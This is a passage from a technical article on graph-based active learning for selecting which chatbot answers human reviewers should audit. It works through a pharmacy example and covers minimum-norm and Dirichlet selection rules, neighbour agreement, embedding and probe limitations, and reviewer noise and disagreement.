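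Unlike expected error reduction, this rule can also explore before anyone has found a failure. When τ is positive, it picks the output whose pass score has decayed most.

The analyst has to decide how long to explore. Miller and Calder multiply τ by a fixed fraction after each audit, much as the weight a_t fades in the model-change rules, and set τ to 0 after 2K audits. In their tests, K is the number of clusters, which they knew in advance. If the pharmacy's answers formed 200 clusters, τ would reach 0 only after the 400th and last audit, although it would be very small well before then.

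### What the theorem guarantees

Miller and Calder prove that the rule explores first in an idealised setting, where the pool grows indefinitely while the number of verdicts stays fixed. The proof depends on the reweighting because the ordinary harmonic prediction has no useful limit in that setting.

It compares two bounds. Take an unread cluster surrounded by a thinly populated band of width 2s, in which the density of outputs is at most ρ. For pass/fail verdicts, the norm inside the cluster is at most

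√2 exp(−(s/4)√(τ/ρ)).

Within a distance r of any audited output, the norm is at least 1 − 2^(−b/2), where b > 0 measures how sharply the reweighting rises near a verdict. If s√(τ/ρ) is 12 and b is 2, the first bound is 0.07 and this one is 0.5. Whenever the first bound is lower, the rule audits the unread cluster before it audits another output within r of an earlier one.

The rule can still take many audits from a known cluster, as long as they are at least r apart. The limit is the *packing number*, the largest number of points that fit in the cluster at that spacing. For a cluster 10r wide, this is about 10 along a line, more than 100 in a square and more than 1,000 in a cube. Text features usually have hundreds of dimensions, so the limit could far exceed the pharmacy's 400 audits. Raising τ lowers the first bound, but it also requires a smaller r, which raises the packing number.

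The proof also assumes that gaps separate the classes, that the density changes smoothly, that the unread cluster is far from existing verdicts, and that no audited output is an outlier between clusters. To meet the last condition, an analyst can exclude the 10% of outputs where the density is lowest. This barely changed the results in Miller and Calder's tests, but in an audit the excluded outputs might include the strangest failures.

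Even under these assumptions, the theorem is about finding clusters, which may not correspond to kinds of failure. The answer recommending 50 milligrams is probably within r of the one recommending 5, so once a reviewer has approved the safe answer, the rule won't select the dangerous one until it has explored everything else.

### Tests with hidden clusters

Ordinary benchmarks are a weak test of exploration if the program starts with a label from every class. Miller and Calder therefore merged the ten digits of MNIST into three classes: 0, 3, 6 and 9; 1, 4 and 7; and 2, 5 and 8. The program started with one label per class, so it had to discover the other seven digits. This resembles an audit in which "fail" covers several unrelated problems. They did the same with FashionMNIST, which has ten types of clothing, and with EMNIST, whose 47 handwritten characters they merged into five classes.

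In averages over ten runs, minimum-norm sampling was the most accurate method on all three datasets and the best at finding every cluster. It also did well when some clusters were much larger than others. On Isolet, a dataset of spoken letters where uncertainty sampling had done worse than random selection, minimum-norm sampling was about as accurate as V-optimality and found all 26 letters sooner.

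V-optimality was too slow to run in full on the large image datasets. A version that kept only the broadest patterns in the graph did badly on MNIST and FashionMNIST, apparently because it kept choosing from one cluster. Keeping all the patterns and scoring only 500 random candidates worked much better but took about six minutes per choice, as long as a pharmacy reviewer takes to read an answer. Minimum-norm sampling uses only the current scores.

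The results on when to stop exploring are less clear. On a square of points with one straight boundary, a fixed τ limited accuracy because the rule never concentrated on the boundary. On the image datasets, letting τ fall to 0 had no clear benefit, even after the rule had found every cluster. Miller and Calder suspect that real data have a more complicated cluster structure than two-dimensional examples do.

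### Counting borrowed verdicts

Miller and Ryan Murray's *Dirichlet Active Learning* replaces the Gaussian field with a model built for categories. Each audit adds one pass or one fail to the count at the audited output, and a fraction of one to the counts at similar outputs. The fraction comes from the graph and shrinks with distance. If an output has a passes and b fails, including a small starting amount of each, its predicted chance of failing is b/(a + b). The variance of that estimate is

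ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1)).

The basic rule is to audit the output with the highest variance. Suppose every output starts with 0.1 of each verdict, and a nearby audit contributes 0.8.

| Verdicts near the output | Predicted chance of failing | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.208 |
| One pass | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Two passes | 0.06 | 0.019 |
| One pass and one fail | 0.5 | 0.089 |

The first and last rows have the same prediction, so uncertainty sampling would rank them equally, but the variance is more than twice as high where nobody has read any outputs.

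A second verdict can also raise the variance, which is 0.045 after one pass and doubles if the next nearby verdict is a fail. This can't happen in a Gaussian field, so the Dirichlet rule would be more likely than the Gaussian one to send a reviewer back to a group of refund answers with mixed verdicts. However, the 63% guarantee for V- and Σ-optimality no longer applies, because it requires that an extra audit never increases the uncertainty.

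Miller and Murray also tried drawing each audit at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × variance), where λ controls how strongly the draw favours uncertain outputs. Every unread output then has some chance of being selected, which is necessary for correcting a failure rate estimate by weighting.

They prove that this random version probably reaches K clusters in K audits if the graph separates the clusters well. Purely random draws from ten equal clusters would reach all ten in ten audits only 0.04% of the time. The guarantee is much weaker for small clusters. For a cluster the size of the 60 refund answers (0.6% of the pool), it gives no useful bound unless the graph misplaces fewer than about 0.6% of each cluster's members.

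The tests used two hyperspectral images, MNIST, and FashionMNIST, with the digits and clothing types each merged into three classes as before. On random 10% samples of MNIST and FashionMNIST, Σ-optimality and a model-change rule often gained accuracy fastest. The random Dirichlet version came close and found the clusters more consistently. On the full datasets, it roughly matched the best rules on MNIST and beat them all on FashionMNIST. The random Dirichlet version's computing time grows only linearly with the size of the pool.

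Miller and Murray chose the method's distance setting by trial and error. They based two other settings on twice the number of clusters, which they knew but a pharmacy would have to guess.

### Deciding when to stop exploring

*Topology-Aware Active Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls Miller and Calder's schedule for τ "rigid and ad hoc", because the right moment to stop depends on the graph. It uses *Balanced Forman curvature*, which is close to −2 for two outputs with no neighbours in common and rises as they share more. In a graph where each output links to at least k others, a curvature above −2 + 4/k means that two outputs belong to the same neighbourhood. The program keeps τ fixed until the curvature between a new pick and some earlier pick exceeds that value, and then sets τ to 0.

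This happened after about 30 labels on the simple square and about 100 on EMNIST, where there was more to explore. Accuracy jumped on every dataset when τ became 0. That conflicts with Miller and Calder's finding that reducing τ didn't clearly help on images, so it is unclear whether a pharmacy should ever stop exploring.

The same measure can choose the first audits before there are any verdicts. The program repeatedly picks the output that shares least with those it has already picked. After 100 labels, the harmonic method had these accuracies:

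| Dataset | Curvature | Picks spaced by path length | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 64.1% | 48.9% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 79.7% | 74.2% | 69.1% |

A good start mattered even more when the program then chose 15 items at a time. After a random start, accuracy sometimes fell when these batches began, and the same could happen with a team of reviewers working in parallel.

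However, curvature favours outputs with many links, and on MNIST and FashionMNIST the researchers considered only the 1% of items with the most links. The same cutoff would leave 100 candidates on the pharmacy's graph and could easily exclude all 40 answers about children's medicines.

A better graph can also help. *Fermat Active Laplace Learning for Semi-Supervised Hyperspectral Image Classification* (Buranasiri and Murphy, 2026) keeps the minimum-norm rule but measures distance along paths through other items. The length of a path is found by raising the length of each step to a power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. This makes a path of many short steps shorter than a single step of the same total length. With p = 8, two items 10 units apart are only 1.3 apart if a row of items one unit apart connects them, while items on opposite sides of an empty gap stay far apart.

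On the hyperspectral image Salinas A, this raised accuracy after 20 queries from 90.1% to 98.4%. On part of another image, Pavia, two versions of the method raised accuracy after 30 queries from 84.2% to 89.2% and 90.6%. But when Buranasiri and Murphy weighted Pavia's nine classes equally, the first version lowered average accuracy from 62.5% to 59.9%, and the second raised it only to 63.1%. Most of the gain was therefore in the larger classes. If failures are rare, a pharmacy could see the same rise in overall accuracy without finding any more failures.

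### When new outputs join the pool

All these tests used a graph built over a fixed pool of items before labelling began, but a chatbot keeps producing new answers. The simplest way to add each one is to link it to its nearest neighbours and give it the weighted average of their predictions, leaving everything else unchanged.

That is only an approximation, because a new output creates new routes for the random walk. Suppose a new output F links to B and D in the chain from A to E, where A has passed and E has failed. F's prediction is 0.5, the average of B's 0.25 and D's 0.75. When the program recalculates the whole graph, F stays at 0.5, but B rises to 0.33 and D falls to 0.67, even though there have been no new audits. In a graph that links each output to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, F might also displace some of the old links. The multipliers γ change too, because they depend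 on the size of the pool.

Methods such as DynLP reduce the computing needed for these updates, but the selection rule also has to cover new topics. A list of 400 audits fixed in advance by V-optimality contains no answers that arrived later. Minimum-norm sampling can add them, provided τ is still positive. If the pharmacy starts selling a new vaccine, the first answers about it will be far from every audited answer, so both scores for each will be small and the rule will soon select one of these answers.

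If τ has already reached 0 and the vaccine answers connect only to answers that have passed, their norm is 1, the highest possible, and the rule leaves them until last. If they instead connect to nothing outside their own group, the equations have no unique solution. A pharmacy that audits a growing pool would therefore need to raise τ again whenever a new group of answers appears, or reserve some audits for recent answers.

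## Do similar outputs get the same verdict?

Every selection rule described so far assumes that linked outputs tend to pass or fail together. *Neighbour agreement* is how much more often linked outputs get the same verdict than they would by chance. When it is high, one audit of a refund answer is evidence about dozens of others. The field spreads verdicts along the links even if there is no agreement, and its predictions then get worse. The pharmacy can't look up its own level of agreement because that depends on its chatbot's mistakes and on how the analyst builds the graph.

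### Building the graph

The most common features are *text embeddings*, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers from a model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. An analyst can also use *activations*, the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads or writes. A third option is to have a judge model answer fixed questions about each output, such as whether the dose matches the leaflet, and use its answers as features.

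The analyst must also decide which text to embed. If only the answer is embedded, "take 10 millilitres" gets the same embedding whether the customer asked about an adult or a baby. Long outputs may exceed the embedding model's limit. The model tested in *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) processes at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it would leave out about nine-tenths of a 10,000-word agent transcript.

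Linking every pair of the pharmacy's 10,000 answers would take 50 million links, so programs usually keep only the links from each output to its k nearest neighbours. The image-labelling method in *Probabilistic Label Spreading* (Klees, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) links two items if either is among the other's k nearest.

If k is small, the graph can split into pieces that contain no verdicts. A large k forces links between unlike outputs. With k = 100, each of the 60 refund answers would have at least 41 neighbours outside the group. Large values can still work well for broad trends. In *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, Li (2025) used AI models' results on the k questions most similar to a given question to predict how well they would answer it. Raising k from 10 to 100 improved the average score from 49.2 to 52.7 out of 100.

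The kernel width σ determines how quickly a link's weight falls with distance. Suppose an answer has neighbours at distances 0.2 and 0.4. With σ = 0.1, the link to the nearer neighbour is about 160,000 times as heavy as the other, so the farther neighbour hardly counts. With σ = 0.4, it is about twice as heavy, and with σ = 2 the weights are almost equal. Klees and colleagues set the width from the average distance to the k-th neighbour, which requires no verdicts. This gives the weights a sensible scale, but it can't show whether the features are related to correctness.

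### Near-copies with opposite verdicts

Researchers usually compare embeddings by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Adeola used it to compare 8,327 passages with two variants of each, a near-copy with one fact changed and a rewrite meant to keep every fact. One near-copy replaced magnesium with beryllium in a physics abstract. In 99.58% of cases, the near-copy was closer to the original than the rewrite was. Average similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the rewrites.

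A graph would make this gap much larger. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 × (1 − cosine similarity). With σ² = 0.1, the link to the near-copy would have a weight of 0.85, and the link to the faithful rewrite a weight of 0.03.

The test somewhat overstates the problem because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. The gap was smaller for shorter rewrites, but even in the shortest quarter the near-copies were closer to the originals on average. After Adeola trained the model on similar examples, the share of cases in which it placed the faithful rewrite closer rose from 0.42% to 29%.

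Embedding models are particularly weak at distinguishing numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. Some models did much better on certain formats, reaching at best 74% on numbers such as 0.8. The pharmacy's answers recommending 5 and 50 milligrams also differ only in the number.

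Negation causes a similar problem. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), by Frias, examined a check in an agent system that used cosine similarity to decide whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", where the two instructions had a similarity of 0.96.

But embeddings do seem to contain some information about such reversals. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original. With the two strongest embedding models, a randomly chosen paraphrase scored higher than a randomly chosen reversal 79% to 90% of the time (an *AUROC* of 0.79 to 0.90). These figures are rough because Frias used only ten pairs of each kind per task, but they suggest that differences in wording usually outweigh the information about reversals.

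All these researchers wrote or generated their pairs to be difficult, so their results prove that near-copies can deserve opposite verdicts, but not how often this happens in a real pool. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives the same wrong deadline 60 times, similar wording predicts the verdict very well. The pharmacy has to measure how often similar outputs get the same verdict in its own pool.

### Comparing agreement with chance

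The basic test is to count the links whose two outputs got the same verdict and compare that share with chance. If a fraction p of outputs fail, two unrelated outputs get the same verdict with probability

(1 − p)² + p².

If 10% of outputs fail, two outputs picked at random get the same verdict 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. So if the verdicts match on 85% of links, most of that agreement comes from passes being common, and an analyst who looked only at the 85% could overrate the graph.

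The figure is easier to interpret as the share of a failed output's neighbours that also fail. If every output has the same number of links and 10% fail, the relation is:

| Links with equal verdicts | Failed output's neighbours that also fail | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | −0.11 |
| 82% | 10% | 0 |
| 85% | 25% | 0.17 |
| 91% | 55% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

Even a graph that linked failures only to passes would have equal verdicts on 80% of its links. When 85% of links have equal verdicts, a failure raises a neighbour's chance of failing from 10% to 25%, which helps find more failures. But it improves predictions across the pool only slightly, because the best possible use of one neighbour's verdict would reduce the squared error by 2.8%, the square of the correlation between neighbours' verdicts.

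The Gaussian field doesn't make the best possible use of the agreement between linked outputs, because it assumes how strong that agreement is instead of measuring it. In the chain from A to E, a verdict on C moves the prediction for B by half of the surprise. With a correlation of 0.17, B's actual chance of failing would move by only 0.17 of the surprise. Because that is less than half as far, the update would make B's prediction worse on average, if it was correct before. The update would improve the prediction only if the correlation were above 0.25, which corresponds to equal verdicts on 86.5% of links.

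The pharmacy would also need many audits to measure agreement this way. If each of its 10,000 answers has ten links, 400 random audits would cover both ends of only about 80 links. If 10% of answers fail, the measured agreement rate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the pharmacy couldn't reliably tell 85% agreement from 82%.

Auditing the neighbours of known failures is more efficient. Suppose staff audit 200 answers at random, find 20 failures, and then audit five neighbours of each. If the graph carries no information, about ten of those 100 neighbours will fail. If 85% of neighbouring pairs get the same verdict, about 25 will. But if only 3% of answers fail, staff would find about six failures in the first 200 audits and have only 30 neighbours to check.

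### Agreement between topics and within them

The 60 refund answers could produce high agreement just because the chatbot does badly on refunds. In that case, a manager could use each topic's failure rate instead of a graph. The links add information only if neighbours also agree within a topic.

Research on *routing*, the task of choosing which AI model should answer a question, provides a fairly direct test. It uses records of whether each of several models answered each question correctly, so the labels describe real model outputs, but the features usually come from the question alone.

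*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) analysed two such collections, RouterBench (34,771 questions and 11 models) and SPROUT (43,887 questions and 13 models). Each combines several benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, law and common sense. On RouterBench, 95.5% of a question's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own benchmark, compared with 29.6% for random questions. The embeddings therefore grouped questions by type very well.

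They were much worse at sorting questions by difficulty, measured as the share of models that answered correctly. Torti and colleagues compared each question's ten nearest neighbours within its topic with all the other questions in that topic. On RouterBench, the neighbours were only 4% closer in difficulty to the question than a typical question was. On SPROUT they were 25% closer, although the researchers note that unlabelled subtopics may explain part of this.

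Li found seemingly much stronger agreement, but the result shows a real overall trend, not how reliable a single link is. On a set of science questions and a set of mathematics questions, models' results were more similar on questions that were closer together, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88 between distance and similarity of results. Li calculated these correlations after grouping the pairs of questions by distance and averaging each group. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual pairs, so the correlations can be close to −1 even if many neighbours disagree.

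Li also found that simple averaging over neighbours predicted about as well as complicated methods. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *The Routing Plateau* with 21 methods on five benchmarks. The leading methods all had nearly the same accuracy, 10 to 30 percentage points below a perfect choice of model. Lu and colleagues concluded that the methods mostly learn which models are good in general and fail to predict whether a model will get a particular question right. Ten times as much training data, larger encoders and fine-tuning added only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest also looking at part of the model's answer, which an audit can do because the answers already exist.

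New topics are also a problem. When Torti and colleagues removed a question's own benchmark from the records, most of the question's nearest neighbours came from a single other benchmark. That benchmark was the best predictor of how the models would compare in only 7 of 91 comparisons on RouterBench and 21 of 78 on SPROUT. The graph could likewise link the pharmacy's first answers about a new vaccine to answers about an older one, even if the chatbot makes different mistakes about the two.

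### Separating correct from incorrect answers

Features taken from the answers could do better, but the results depend on the kind of mistakes in the answers. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested whether text similarity can reveal *hallucinations*, here meaning claims that an answer's source documents don't support. Its main method combined three measures of how well an answer matches its sources, with a cutoff set to catch about 95% of hallucinations.

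The method flagged none of the faithful answers when Sinha created the errors by swapping answers between questions. When models had produced the errors themselves, it flagged 100% of the faithful answers in one collection, 88% in another and 50% in a third. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, flagged only 7% of the faithful answers in the first collection. It also caught fewer hallucinations (67%), but Sinha estimates that the embedding method would still flag about 78% of faithful answers if it were set to catch the same share.

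This experiment measured the distance from each answer to its sources, whereas a similarity graph uses the distance between answers. Even so, it suggests that swapped or scrambled answers are a poor way to test an audit graph, because real mistakes are much harder to tell apart from correct answers. It also supports using a judge model's findings as features. If the judge records "wrong dose" for two answers about different medicines, the graph could link them even though they share few words.

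*A novel hallucination classification framework* (2025) reports the opposite, that hallucinated answers form a distinct cluster in embedding space. Its main evidence is that the centre of the true answers is closer to the centre of the models' correct answers than to the centre of the hallucinated answers. Two groups can have different centres and still overlap heavily, so this doesn't show that an answer's nearest neighbours share its verdict.

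Activations seem more promising, because a model may process a question differently when it is about to answer incorrectly. Researchers test this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations recorded after a model had read a trivia question but before it began to answer. The probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, and also worked on other sets of factual questions. This held for three families of models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

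Other studies found that such probes don't carry over well between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on different tasks and found that the probes had little in common. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared the directions that separate correct from incorrect answers on three sets of questions. Across five models, no two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most were nearly at right angles. Mixed pools such as the pharmacy's may therefore need a separate probe for each kind of question.

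Long reasoning can also weaken the signal. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on one model that reasoned at length had an AUROC of only 0.64, and a more flexible probe reached 0.76.

Activations may also add little to what a good detector can learn from the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from output-side information, then added activations. This raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

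### Why a good probe can coexist with a poor graph

Even a successful probe doesn't show that neighbouring outputs get the same verdict. A probe can rely on the few features that matter, but the usual distance formula gives every feature the same weight.

Suppose an answer has 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them is two units higher on average for wrong answers. A probe that uses only this feature classifies 84% of answers correctly. The expected squared distance between two answers is 2,000 if they have the same verdict and 2,004 if they have different ones, so an answer's nearest neighbours are hardly more likely to share its verdict than randomly chosen answers.

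The features that vary most in real activations probably reflect the task or subject. Azizian and colleagues found that activations from different tasks form clearly separate clusters, and Torti and colleagues found much the same for text embeddings.

The analyst could instead build the graph from a probe's score or a few judge features, so that distance depends mainly on things related to the verdict. But training a probe requires verdicts, and audits used to choose the features can't also serve as an independent test of the graph.

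### When the audited model supplies the features

If the activations come from the chatbot under audit, the graph can inherit its mistakes. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish hallucinations where the model has no relevant knowledge from those where it relies on a false association from its training. The activations for the second kind largely overlapped with those for correct answers, because they mainly reflected whether the model was recalling something, not whether what it recalled was true.

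Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has learned the adult dose for a children's medicine. Its activations could look the same as when it recalls a correct dose, which would place the dangerous answer among answers that pass. If it makes the same mistake in 40 answers, those answers may still be close together because they share a subject. Auditing one could then expose the rest, though a mistake that appears in only one answer would be harder to find.

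A judge built from the same model creates a similar dependence. If the judge makes the same error about the dose, it will mark the dose as correct. Activations from an updated chatbot also may not be comparable with the old ones, in which case the analyst would have to rebuild the graph.

A different model can supply the activations. Torti and colleagues passed each question through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, and used its activations to find neighbours. For questions from unfamiliar benchmarks, these neighbours predicted the other models' scores with 14% less squared error on RouterBench and 22% less on SPROUT than neighbours found with text embeddings. Part of the improvement came from the new neighbours being much more likely to have the same answer format, such as multiple choice. Using a separate model avoids depending directly on the chatbot, but two models trained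 on similar text may still have learned some of the same falsehoods.

### Failures that cluster

Neighbours are more likely to agree when the verdict concerns what an output is about. In *SYNAPSE-G*, Tavakkol, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched 39,565 social media comments for those targeting transgender people, which made up 6.5% of the total. They started with 19 artificial examples, linked comments with similar embeddings, and used label propagation to choose which comments to label next.

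After labelling 2.4% of the comments, they had found 28.6% of the ones they were looking for. About 740 of the 950 comments they labelled, or 78%, were hits, compared with 6.5% for a random search. The success rate fell to about 31% over the next 1,000 or so labels. The easiest cases were evidently close together and the rest more scattered.

People wrote these comments, and the group a comment mentions is largely a matter of topic. A similar graph might work well for finding chatbot answers that contain abuse or refuse a request. The apology loop in the UK AI Security Institute's transcripts would be even easier to find. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a graph can find factual errors, because a correct answer and a wrong one can have the same subject, tone and wording.

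### Graphs where neighbours disagree

Links with low agreement can make predictions worse than using no graph. *Actions Speak Louder Than Prompts* (Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) tested label propagation on networks with very different levels of agreement. Cora is the citation network from the earlier tests, and the other four contain linked university web pages in five classes.

| Network | Neighbours in the same class | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest class | Accuracy of label propagation |
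|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83% | 29% | 77% |
| Cornell | 12% | 42% | 42% |
| Texas | 7% | 59% | 79% |
| Washington | 17% | 46% | 15% |
| Wisconsin | 16% | 44% | 14% |

On the Washington and Wisconsin networks, label propagation was far less accurate than always guessing the most common class. A language model given only the text of each page reached 80% and 85% accuracy, respectively.

The Texas network had the lowest agreement, but label propagation did well on it. This may be because Finkelshtein and colleagues averaged over neighbours exactly ten times, so each prediction came from pages an even number of links away. If pages usually link to a different class, pages two links apart can belong to the same one. The Gaussian field couldn't use such a pattern because its covariances are never negative, so a fail can only raise the predictions for other outputs.

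A strong negative correlation between neighbours' verdicts is unlikely in an audit with few failures. If 10% of outputs fail and every output has the same number of links, the correlation can't fall below −0.11. A correlation near zero is the more realistic danger. The links are then useless, but this is easy to miss because a high share of neighbours still get the same verdict.

### Why predicted variance can't check the graph

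The predicted variance falls after every audit, even if the graph carries no information, because it depends only on the links and on which outputs were audited. A steady fall therefore doesn't show that the audits are working.

In the chain from A to E, auditing C lowers the variances of B and D from 0.75 to 0.5. The variances would fall by the same amount even if the verdicts on B, C and D were independent, in which case auditing C would provide no information about B or D. Likewise, shuffling the features among the pharmacy's answers would not change the curve showing how variance falls under V-optimality.

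Random audits can test the field's assumption that similar answers get the same verdict, which the field's own estimates can't do. For each randomly chosen answer, the analyst removes its verdict from the field, predicts it from all the other verdicts and records the squared error. The average squared error should be lower than that from predicting the overall failure rate for every answer, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 when 10% of answers fail.

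Only the random audits should count towards the score, because a selection rule picks unusual outputs. The other verdicts can still help make the predictions. The check is cleanest with a rule like V-optimality, whose choices don't depend on the verdicts. With other rules, a failure in the random sample may have influenced which of its neighbours people read.

The analyst should also compare the field with a forecast that gives each answer the failure rate for its topic. If the field beats the overall rate but not the topic rates, the links within topics add nothing to the forecast, and the pharmacy could choose its audits by topic. An advantage too small to detect with a small random sample, such as an error of 0.0875 instead of 0.09, would hardly justify building a graph.

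## What changes when reviewers make mistakes or disagree?

The basic Gaussian field treats every verdict as certain, so a wrong verdict affects its neighbours as strongly as a correct one. In the chain from A to E, where A has passed and E has failed, suppose C deserves a pass but a reviewer fails it. The predictions for B and D move towards failure when they should move towards a pass, and the uncertainty about both decreases. V-optimality never selects C for a second review, because an output with a verdict has no variance left and scores zero.

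### Adding noise to the field

The usual remedy is to treat a verdict as a noisy measurement. The verdict on output v becomes

y_v = f_v + e,

where f_v is the output's value in the field and e is a random error with mean zero and variance s². Miller and colleagues use this model, and setting s² to zero gives back the basic field.

The error is unrelated to anything else in the pool, so the covariance between the verdict on v and the value at t is still c_vt. The variance of the verdict, however, grows from c_vv to c_vv + s². The prediction for t therefore changes by (y_v − h_v) × c_vt / (c_vv + s²), and its variance falls by c_vt² / (c_vv + s²). Adding up these reductions gives the new V-optimality score:

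Σ_t c_vt² / (c_vv + s²).

The noise-free score had only c_vv in the denominator. The Σ-optimality score changes in the same way, to (Σ_t c_vt)² / (c_vv + s²). Both sums now include outputs reviewers have already read, because those outputs still have some variance.

Suppose s² is 1, the same as C's variance, and the verdicts on A and E are still certain. The mistaken fail now raises C's prediction from 0.5 to 0.75 instead of 1, and moves B and D half as far. A correct verdict would also have half the effect. If a second reviewer then passes C, all three predictions return to their values before either verdict on C.

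A noisy verdict sits on a side node, joined to the output by a link of weight 1/s². Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of node, called a dongle, to attach another classifier's prediction. With s² = 1, a random walk that reaches C ends at the verdict one time in three and otherwise moves on to B or D. C no longer cuts D off from A, so verdicts elsewhere in the graph can help correct a mistake at C.

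Noise also makes V-optimality favor outliers more strongly. In the earlier example, the isolated parking answer scored 10 and the central refund answer scored 6. With s² = 1, they score 9.1 and 3, because the same noise matters less where the variance is large.

### A second opinion or a new output?

Because an audited output keeps some variance, the program can now compare a repeat audit with a new one. With s² = 1, the first audit of C removes 0.75 of the chain's total variance of 2.5. A second audit of C would remove another 0.25, while a first audit of B would remove 0.29, so the new output is slightly better. The answer depends on the noise:

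| Verdict noise s² | Removed by a second audit of C | Removed by a first audit of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Reviewing C a second time becomes the better choice once s² exceeds about 1.38, because most of C's variance then remains after one verdict and C is still the most central of the three outputs.

Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, derived a general condition of this kind for the similar problem of whether to rerun a noisy computer simulation at a setting already tried or try a new one. They also point out that a new setting can itself be rerun later, a possibility that is left out of a rule based only on the next step.

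To use the threshold, the pharmacy has to translate s² into a reviewer's error rate. If a reviewer gives the wrong verdict at random with probability ε, an output that deserves to fail does so with probability 1 − ε, and one that deserves to pass fails with probability ε. Mistakes therefore narrow the gap between good and bad outputs from 1 to 1 − 2ε, as well as adding scatter. Correcting for both gives

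s² = ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)²,

on a scale where C's variance is 0.25, the variance of a verdict that is equally likely to be a pass or a fail. On that scale, the table's s² = 1 corresponds to an error rate of about 15%, and a repeat wins above about 18%.

Repeat audits are more useful at the centre of a large group. Suppose a central refund answer links to one answer that is certain to pass and to 59 other refund answers that have no other links, all with weight 1. After one audit of the central answer with s² = 1, auditing it again scores 10 under V-optimality, while a first audit of any other refund answer scores 6.8. In a group with this structure, the repeat scores higher whenever there are more than 12 refund answers.

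These scores still don't depend on the verdicts, so we can't use them to choose which verdicts look wrong and need a second reviewer. They are also computed as if passes and fails were equally reliable, which is a serious error when failures are rare. Suppose 3% of the pharmacy's answers are failures and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time. In 400 random audits, reviewers would correctly fail about 11 answers and wrongly fail about 19, so most fails would be wrong even though nearly all passes would be right.

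A second reviewer would fix most of this by rereading only those 30 or so fails. If the second reviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's, about 12 answers would fail both times, and 11 of those fails would be correct. The pharmacy should therefore have a second person confirm each fail before the field spreads it to neighbouring answers, regardless of the variance scores.

### How often reviewers disagree

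Researchers often measure agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. It suits audits because it can be calculated even when different people read different outputs. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban selected, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

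When researchers report how often reviewers agree, agreement depends heavily on the question. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) studied a policy assistant for students. Its three raters had an alpha of 0.89 on whether answers kept to their sources, but 0.69 on whether answers were correct. Raters for *ProactBench* (2026), who graded model replies as fail, partial or pass, also reached 0.69. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters reached 0.76 on the main outcome, a scale of how far a model had recognised a user's delusion.

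Three psychiatrists agreed far less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). After practising together for 90 minutes, they rated 360 model responses to mental health messages on eight factors. Alpha was 0.15 overall and negative on four of the factors. They disagreed more about responses concerning suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most harm, than about most other topics.

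The largest set of verdicts comes from HealthBench, a test of medical answers by AI models. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If every disagreement came from independent mistakes, each physician would be wrong about 13% of the time. That is below the 18% error rate at which a repeat audit becomes more useful than a new one in the chain.

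An overall figure can hide a group of much harder items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ratings of commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe their changes. Six raters scored how well each message described the change, on a scale from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages, and on nearly half, their scores were at least two points apart. Developers wrote these messages, so the figures are only indirect evidence about model outputs.

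Alpha also falls when nearly all outputs deserve the same verdict. Two pharmacy reviewers who are each wrong 5% of the time would have an alpha of 0.81 if half the answers were failures, but 0.33 if only 3% were. A low alpha in the pharmacy's audit wouldn't necessarily mean its reviewers were careless, so the analyst should also report how often they disagree.

### Slips, strictness and unclear standards

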